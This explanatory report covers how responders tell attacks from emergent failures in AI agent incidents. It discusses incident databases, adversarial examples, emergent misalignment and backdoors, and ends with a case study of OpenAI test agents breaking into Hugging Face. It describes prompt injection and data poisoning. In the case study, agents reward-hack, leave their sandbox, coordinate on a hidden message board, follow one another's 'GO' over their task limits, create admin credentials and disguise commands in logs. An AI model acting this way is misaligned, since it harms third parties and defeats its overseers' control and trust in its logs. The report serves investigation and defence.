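Kumar and colleagues don't give a figure for how often labelers agreed in the Agent Incident Registry. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. That check could catch mistakes, but it couldn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same labels.

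People disagree even about whether an incident belongs to a given topic. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), average kappa between raters was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for AI chatbots, though there were only a few pairs of raters. Intent is probably harder to judge than topic because a news report may contain no evidence about it.

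A database can at least record doubts about whether an incident was intentional. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes how three language models sorted 6,639 incidents by type of weakness, with a separate tier for incidents on which their classifications did not agree. A similar tier for cause would be more honest than forcing every incident into either "intentional" or "unintentional".

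### One field for two questions

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to recording the distinction a response team needs. It also separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from harm a researcher only showed to be possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without anyone clicking the malicious content. The registry does not count this as realized harm because there was no documented harm to a customer.

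The right-hand columns below cover only incidents in which a language-model agent or similar generative system took the action itself. They leave out self-driving vehicles, cases where the AI was only a target, and cases where a person acted on the AI's answer.

| Class | All records | With realized harm | Generative agents that acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
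| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Safety failures, which by definition have no adversary, make up 19% of all records but 47% of those with realized harm. For the generative agents, the shares are 11% and 42%. Counting every record equally therefore understates how much of the harm involving agents occurs without an attacker. The difference comes from the 285 disclosures and demonstrations, of which only five involved realized harm.

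The website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) defines "in the wild" as an observed "attack, misuse, or campaign". The category can therefore include cases where criminals used AI tools that worked as built, so its total is not a count of attacks on AI alone.

A more basic problem with the class field is that its classes don't all describe the same thing. Kumar and colleagues describe the field as the route by which an event became public, which is true of three classes, but the fourth, "safety failure", describes the cause. Each record has only one class, so if a researcher finds that an agent leaks data without any attack and tells the vendor, the record could be a safety failure or a responsible disclosure. In one record, Microsoft's Copilot returned private code and working passwords from its cache. The paper's summary mentions no attacker, but the class is responsible disclosure.

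This field doesn't show when an incident had mixed causes. In one case from the AI Incident Database, an unknown person reportedly exploited an AI workflow that sorted incoming issue reports for Cline, a coding tool, and published an unauthorised version of the software. Under the registry's rules, such an attack can't be classed as a safety failure, even if a workflow with so much access would eventually have published something wrong by itself. The registry classes a similar incident, in which somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised package, as responsible disclosure. That class shows neither the misuse of the token nor the weakness that exposed it.

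An incident counts as a "safety failure" only if no adversary is known to have played even a small part in it. Incidents that involved both an attacker and a failure of the system itself are therefore counted in the other three classes. Some of the 92 safety failures may be attacks that nobody discovered.

A separate field records the event's "vector", or starting point, such as indirect prompt injection or an autonomous action with no adversary. It also takes a single value, so it can show that an attacker started an incident but not that the agent made it worse. In 113 records, the value is "other".

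The registry's better tool for mixed causes is a set of codes from a list of agent risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. A record can have several codes. "Agent goal hijack" means an attacker's content redirected the agent, while "tool misuse" means the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. If an incident had both codes, a responder would know to remove the attacker's text and limit the tool. Of the 451 records that fit the OWASP list, 350 have more than one code. That isn't a count of mixed-cause incidents, because many of the codes describe different aspects of the same attack, and software rules alone assigned the codes for 175 records.

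### Which incidents become public

Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. His own research also affects the totals. After reading about manipulated election media in Kosovo, he searched earlier local coverage and added a cluster of older cases. He warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs.

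Security research has a similar effect on the Agent Incident Registry. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records on generative agents. Without those records, the share with realized harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. According to the registry's website, "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The authors disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

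Companies can keep both kinds of incident to themselves. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two further incidents came from companies that would share them only anonymously. If a company settles an attack quietly, or uses a backup to restore data its AI system deleted, the incident may never become public. It isn't clear which kind goes unreported more often.

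Public incident reports usually lack the evidence needed to determine the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history.

The longer an investigation takes, the less likely an incident's first label is to reflect the findings. The OECD's monitor creates an entry's summary and other details from three news articles when it adds the incident. It collects further articles for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate incident. If investigators discover an attacker in the third week, the original entry may still describe a malfunction while a second entry describes a hack. The AI Incident Database is more flexible, and Atherton says he may revise titles as he reviews older records.

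### Using the counts in a plan

The registry's figures are a good reason to plan for both kinds of failure. A plan written only for attacks would have been little help in 87 of the 184 events with realized harm. Some AI testing has the same gap. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, and found that every test contained a planted instruction. A company that rehearsed only with these tests would never practise for an agent that deletes a database without an attacker's prompting.

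But a company can't use the counts to estimate which kind it is more likely to face. It would also need to know how many agents were running, what they could access and how often they ran without incident, and no public collection has this information. An office agent that reads strangers' email all day is more exposed to prompt injection than one that works only on internal files, whatever the worldwide totals are.

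The records contain even less about containment. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and no record establishes which tools the agent had permission to use. The registry therefore can't show whether cutting off an agent's access to tools or revoking its credentials works as well after an attack as after an accident.

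## Can responders tell the two apart while the incident is running?

Responders can search the agent's logs and run it again, which gives them better evidence about the cause than the news reports used in incident databases. Even so, they may never be able to rule out an attack, partly because attackers often exploit weaknesses that also cause failures when there is no attack.

### Weaknesses that fail with or without an attacker

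An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a model misreads it. Researchers had tended to see these errors as aberrations caused by the large number of pixels or by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the attacker is exploiting something the model was right to learn.

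They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ of small changes:

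E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Some features help a model classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with a change that people don't notice. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns these fragile features along with the robust ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a random class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until a normally trained model put it in that class, and gave it that class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "ship". They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

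In a harder version of the experiment, each class had a fixed wrong label, so that every dog, say, was labeled a ship. The visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new model still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. It must have learned to do this from the fragile features, which therefore carry real information about those pictures.

A model that relies on fragile features can fail when an attacker, or something in the world, reverses one of them. Microsoft's 2019 catalogue, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, has an entry for deliberate alterations and also lists "natural adversarial examples", which mislead a model without any attacker, among the unintentional failures.

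More recent work narrows the overlap a little. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then checked whether all attacks use fragile features. After each successful attack on a model, they ran the altered picture through four other models trained the same way from different random starting points. If the picture barely changed those models' outputs, the attack had probably exploited a flaw specific to the first model, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

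By one of their cut-offs, about 51% of successful attacks were bugs when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range. At a limit of 8/255, only 0.1% were. Bugs are also easily disrupted. The researchers altered a set of pictures specifically to fool one model and not the others, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The attacked model went back to the right answer for about 86% of them.

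An error that disappears after small random changes to the picture is some evidence of an attacker, since such a precise pattern seems unlikely to arise by accident. Almost all the stronger attacks used fragile features, but about 95% of ordinary attack pictures kept their wrong label after the same changes. These results are for image classifiers, and it isn't clear how far they apply to agents that read text.

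### Invented package names

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made components they install by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In the 2024 study that supplied the questions, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

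If nobody has registered an invented name, the installation fails and the programmer sees an error message. If an attacker has registered it, the same mistake installs the attacker's software. The attacker can find such names by asking the models programming questions, and never needs to contact the programmer or break into the provider's systems. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach customers of several companies.

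This seems to be rare so far. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and somebody registered 25 of them, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one carried malware. Churilov doesn't assume the others were attacks, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. However, the models still recommend at least 23 names that hosted malware until the registries removed it.

An installation of this kind is a mixed-cause incident, and a responder can easily misread it. If the responder asks the model the programmer's question again, the model may well invent the same package name without any text from an attacker, so the incident looks like an ordinary error. The evidence of an attack is in the registry, where the package may have appeared only recently and may contain harmful code.

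### Bad behaviour from narrow training

Training data can produce the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security weakness and no comment or warning.

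As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. It also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to someone fed up with her husband. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

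Models trained on secure code showed nothing similar, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

An attacker could slip such examples into a company's training data, or the company could collect them by accident from careless programmers. Betley and colleagues mention both accidental failure and data poisoning as risks, and add that attacks through fine-tuning services may be harder to spot than people assumed, because the data need not contain the harmful behaviour that results.

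A backdoor is weaker evidence of an attacker than it once seemed, because the trigger may arise without anyone choosing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, but none were when the trip was a road trip.

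The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions and 22.3% of the time when its instructions asked for answers formatted like code. Nobody had designed fishing or code formatting as a trigger. A responder who finds a hidden condition like this in a model can't infer that somebody put it there.

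The effect is at least fairly predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An investigator who knows which questions set off the behaviour can therefore search for training data that resembles them. This can help find the data, but it won't show how it got into the training set.

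### The model's own confidence

Attackers can also manipulate a model's confidence, which makes it a less reliable sign of whether a failure is accidental. Low confidence might otherwise suggest an accident, because uncertainty on unfamiliar input is a common source of emergent failure. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that lowers the model's confidence in its correct answers and raises its confidence in its mistakes, without changing any answers. Because accuracy stays the same, nobody has an obvious reason to suspect an attack.

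Attackers may find it easier to manipulate a system's uncertainty estimate than to change its answers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), attacks that targeted only the estimate shifted it more effectively than attacks that also tried to cause a wrong answer.

Language models add another difficulty because they rarely state low confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports this, along with very large shifts in stated confidence when phrases added to the prompt asked for a different level.

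Confidence can also stay high when an attack succeeds. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), text planted in the pages a model called Jev 1.13 was reading cut its accuracy from 94.79% to 36.81%, but its average confidence was still 83.37%. Requiring higher confidence before the model could act blocked more of its decisions, but some wrong ones still passed. High confidence isn't a reliable sign of an attack either, because a model that has learned the wrong goal can also be highly confident.

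### The records an investigation needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan offer a more systematic approach in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which borrows from the way aviation investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
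- **Contextual factors** come from the situation: the task, the available tools and the information that the agent reads.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The label doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

Applied to the office agent that emailed contracts on two different days, the framework gives this result.

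| Group | Monday (planted text) | Thursday (wrong Dana) | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding passed hidden text to the model | No rule made the agent ask when two contacts shared a name | Scaffolding logs, change logs, training details |
| Contextual | A stranger's instruction was in the PDF | The request was ambiguous | User prompts, documents read, tool records |
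| Cognitive | The agent treated a document's text as a command | The agent misunderstood who Dana was | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

Both leaks have an entry in every row, and the framework has no separate group for attacks. It classes prompt injection with unclear web pages as a problem with information, and poisoned data with unrepresentative data as a problem with training. This suits an investigator who wants to find everything that needs fixing, and it lets a responder fill in much of the table before knowing whether there was an attacker.

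The records may not exist, though. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs by default and keep them longer if an investigation needs them. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered agreements to store nothing for approved customers. Those customers would have to rely on their own logs.

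Responders can confirm an attack without knowing why the system complied. Ezell and colleagues examined a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. They could identify the malicious text and the missing filters from public information, but they couldn't establish whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden command for a trusted request or had recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. They would have needed Copilot's logs and written reasoning to find out.

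Outsiders have far less evidence to work with. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a browsing agent that follows an injected instruction and starts copying data from somebody else's system. The system's owner sees strange requests or missing data, but not the deployment that caused them. The paper classifies this as unintentional harm, along with misread goals and misconfigured tasks, because the agent's operator didn't want any of these outcomes. An outsider usually can't tell which of the three causes was responsible.

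### Four diagnostic tests

The quickest test is usually to trace the harmful action back through the log to the instruction that led to it. On Monday, this leads to the white text in the supplier's PDF. On Thursday, it leads to the employee's request and an address book with two people named Dana. Responders need the text exactly as the model received it, since the PDF looks harmless on a screen. The trace is harder if the agent keeps notes between sessions or receives messages from other agents, because the instruction may have arrived days earlier.

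Finding a suspicious instruction doesn't prove that it caused the incident. Business documents often contain requests to forward or approve things, and the agent may have ignored this one. If responders trace the incident and find nothing, a backdoor is still possible.

Responders can replay the run without the suspect document, in a copy of the system that can't send real email. If the leak stops, the document probably mattered. The comparison is fair only if the model version, settings and tool state are the same. Substituting a clean PDF is better than deleting the original, because a missing file alone sent some agents off course in Jha and colleagues' trials. The replay should start from a copy of the agent's memory saved before it opened the document, in case the document changed that memory.

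One replay isn't enough, because a model can respond differently each time. Suppose the agent leaks the contracts in 30% of runs whether or not the PDF is there. The chance that five replays without the PDF would all show no leak is still 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and a hasty team would then blame the PDF. With nine replays, that chance falls to about 4%.

Checking whether the same behaviour appears in unrelated sessions helps responders tell a problem in one document from a problem in the model. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. A change like that affects people who have no documents in common, which points towards the system. Even then, the exact cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination.

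When responders search sessions, they need to include ones that resemble the incident in subject and format. A search of general conversations with the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on fish recipes would have found nothing wrong. A widespread problem can still be an attack, since an attacker can poison a model that everyone uses or send the same planted text to a thousand companies.

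The slowest test is to check the data and the weights for tampering. Checking the weights is easy, because a developer can compare the running model's digital fingerprint with the stored fingerprint of the approved version and see within minutes whether anyone has changed the file. But if an attacker poisoned the data used to train the approved version, the fingerprints will still match, and the comparison won't detect the attack.

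Checking the data is harder because harmful examples can look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model to misbehave, had it produce sequences of numbers, and discarded any containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model became misaligned after training on the remaining sequences, even though a person reading them would find nothing to remove.

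Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compare training examples by their effect on the model instead of their appearance. They calculate the direction in which each example would push the model's weights, and score how closely it matches the direction in which examples of the harmful behaviour would push them. They tested this on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, mixed with similar but secure code. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scores higher 60.4% of the time with one fine-tuned model and 86.5% with another, where chance would be 50%.

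The method is fast enough to use during a live incident. It processed all 939,343 examples in a training dataset in about an hour on eight high-end chips. With these scores, it can narrow down the possible causes but not identify the actual one. It also can't identify an attacker. When Reddy and colleagues applied it to that dataset, the examples it linked to unsafe behaviour included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories, and there was no suggestion that anyone had planted them.

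A company that only deploys an agent can usually run the first three tests itself, if it has kept good logs. It will normally need the developer's help to check the training data.

### Automatic detection of attacks

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that software can reliably flag small malicious alterations to an input as it arrives. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, and researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build.

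Suppose a classifier comes with a detector that accepts every genuine picture and rejects any altered version within distance ε of the original that the classifier would get wrong. If an attacker alters a picture by at most ε/2, the defender can search everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that range. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector would have rejected it if the classifier got it wrong. Classifying that picture therefore gives the right answer for every alteration up to ε/2.

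The search would take far too long to be practical, but it gives a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any that anyone had built, which suggests that those detectors would do much worse against an attacker who knew about them.

This proof doesn't directly cover prompt injection, where the attacker adds whole sentences instead of making tiny changes. A scanner could well catch white text on a white page. Still, responders shouldn't treat a clean detector result as evidence of an accident unless they know how often the detector misses attacks.

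### Confusion or a harmful aim

If responders find no attacker, they may still want to know whether the agent misunderstood its task or competently pursued something nobody wanted. Several 2026 studies have had to make this distinction, mostly based on what the agent wrote.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for agents that make a concerted effort towards a harmful outcome the user didn't want. If an agent knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save, the paper classes that as a general mistake. The researchers tell the two apart using the agent's written reasoning, which they call an "imperfect proxy". Ezell and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and that developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating may teach it to hide the cheating.

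*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for cases of AI systems that may be pursuing their own aims. It instructs the language model that scores the cases to assume an ordinary error when it is unsure. The paper acknowledges that the line between following instructions badly and having different goals is blurred, and expects error to become a less plausible explanation as models become more capable. A response team that adopted the same default would need to revisit it with each new model.

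Misunderstandings also take more than one form. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real sessions, separates agents that failed to do what a developer explicitly said from agents that misjudged what the developer meant. Thursday's leak belongs in the second group. The study counts a failure only if the developer objects in the conversation, and it leaves out work the agent took on by itself. A response team has to include both kinds of case, because a leak may draw no objection until the recipient calls.

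Knowing whether an agent acted deliberately or was confused doesn't settle whether there was an attack. An agent that follows a planted instruction may plan as carefully as one that chose a harmful course unprompted, so deliberate behaviour in the log is consistent with either. Signs of confusion are weak evidence of an accident, since an attacker may have caused the confusion.

### Combining the evidence

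No single test is conclusive, but responders can combine several with Bayes' theorem. They start with the odds of an attack, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. They then multiply the odds by a ratio for each finding:

new odds = old odds × P(finding if attack) / P(finding if no attack)

As an illustration, suppose a team thinks 20% of incidents like this one are attacks. It finds a document with embedded instructions, which it would expect in 90% of attacks and 10% of other incidents. It then replays the run without the document, and the agent misbehaves anyway. The team would expect that result in 10% of attacks and 80% of other incidents.

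| Stage | If attack | If no attack | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Document with instructions found | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Behaviour persists without it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 22% |

The two findings almost cancel out. If the team had stopped investigating after finding the document, it would have put the probability of an attack at 69%. If the behaviour had stopped in the replay, that probability would have risen to about 91%. These figures don't show whether the team can safely wait for the replay before acting.

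The answer also depends heavily on estimates that nobody can make precisely. If 40% of the company's harmless incidents involve a document with instructions in it, perhaps because staff often write notes for AI assistants, finding one raises the probability only to 36%. A final figure of 22% is still too high to stop looking for an intruder, especially since operators of industrial plants have mistaken attacks for equipment faults.

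The weakest estimate is probably the 10% chance that the behaviour would persist after an attack. It assumes the agent needed the attacker's document to fail. If the attacker exploited a weakness that also causes failures without an attack, or if the document had left a note in the agent's memory, the behaviour could easily continue without the document. If that chance is 50% instead of 10%, the same replay leaves the probability of an attack at 58%.

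## What happened when one event was an attack to one company and a malfunction to another?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and responded as it would to any intruder. Four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own and had been trying to cheat on a test. Nobody had told them to access Hugging Face. The event was an attack for Hugging Face and an emergent failure for OpenAI, and both companies have published enough about their responses to compare them.

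The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and ran them inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never planned to release, and a smaller part came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

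### From the first notes to the disclosure

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they could all install software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. In May they began leaving notes for each other there, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
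| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out Artifactory |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, revokes credentials and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
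| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent system |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Matching credentials connect the two companies' investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

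OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already done so because its intruder had used them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies linked their investigations through the stolen credentials and the server name, before either had worked out what kind of incident it was dealing with.

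### How Hugging Face responded to an unknown intruder

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when a language model that sorts its security alerts helped connect several of them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the weaknesses in its data-processing software that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. At the time of the disclosure, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents, but suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one (a model anyone can download and run).

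Both guesses were wrong, but this doesn't seem to have weakened the containment. Every step secured Hugging Face's own machines and credentials, which was necessary whoever had broken in and didn't require settling who was to blame. Hugging Face had long since shut the agents out by August, when Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law and compared the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab.

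Uncertainty added to the recovery work. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell the test code the agents had left scattered around from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's continued access.

Hugging Face ran into a similar problem during its investigation when it tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own hardware, and finished the analysis in hours. It estimates that this work would usually take days.

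Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its network but could not switch them off, and from 13 to 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of the main coordinators. The other agents had found little that helped them with the test, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The intrusion may therefore have ended partly by luck, and it isn't clear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped and how much had already ended on its own.

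### What OpenAI had to do as well

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, for unusual use of credentials inside the company's research systems. Nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face at the time. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The log entry for those secrets is from 14:43, so stopping the tests within Microsoft's one-hour target would probably have protected them.

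Much of OpenAI's response was ordinary security work. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. An intrusion by an outsider could have required the same cleanup. OpenAI's response differed from Hugging Face's because OpenAI also owned the agents.

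| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Shut the intruder out and revoked credentials | Revoked credentials, stopped the tests, restricted network access and shut down the prototype |
| Eradicate | Closed the weaknesses and rebuilt machines | Did the same, then locked away the prototype's weights and stopped training it |
| Recover | Restored systems from clean copies | Restarted work case by case under new limits, and delayed training of other models |
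| Learn | Introduced faster alerts and stricter controls | Changed what training rewards and when staff must stop a test |

OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the prototype than to stop the test. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another saved copy that it had found since.

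On 19 July, agents running an internal model other than the prototype found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create new administrator credentials, so they didn't need to repeat the original break-in. OpenAI therefore had to do the ordinary clean-up of removing leftover keys as well as lock away the prototype, which was likely to look for new ones.

### The causes that investigators found

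OpenAI (2026) first announced the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later explained that it had initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" but had since traced it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. By that account, it was a control incident in the sense of the October guidance, which came out later.

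In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its clearest evidence concerns the tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

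(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that unsolvable tasks alone caused the behaviour. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to use the board, and a hard task gives an agent more to reason about. But an ordinary search for an intruder would not have found either pattern, because both concern what OpenAI asked the agents to do and how long it let them try.

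Training had also encouraged the behaviour. During one run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken, and OpenAI's system sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders (programs that score an agent's work) that assess how an agent completed a task. These graders give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

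Wijk and colleagues described much the same behaviour as OpenAI had, after studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI drew on this investigation for its own report, so the two accounts are only partly independent.

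The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first announcement and Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier quotes, both describe an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not make that check.

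It took five weeks for this explanation to replace "stealing the answers," and neither company needed it to contain the incident. Preventing another incident might depend on it, because a company that believed its agents wanted the answers could hide the answers better and expect no repeat.

The investigation also found reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made one command look like another in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both findings may be correct if they concern different copies of the record, but responders would need to know which copy they were reading.

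Even an accurate log could mislead responders. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, after noting that its task was to exploit its assigned target, "not external HF". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped went ahead. A responder tracing this action back would find an instruction that didn't come from the operator, which is what a prompt injection looks like, but the message came from another of OpenAI's own agents. A small sample of logs could mislead in the opposite direction, because some agents read the board and refused to take part.

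### Why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July

The intrusion followed a seemingly competent security response. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account and unauthorised software in Artifactory. They took the service offline, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the weakness and reported it to Artifactory's developer. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents reached the internet again by a different route.

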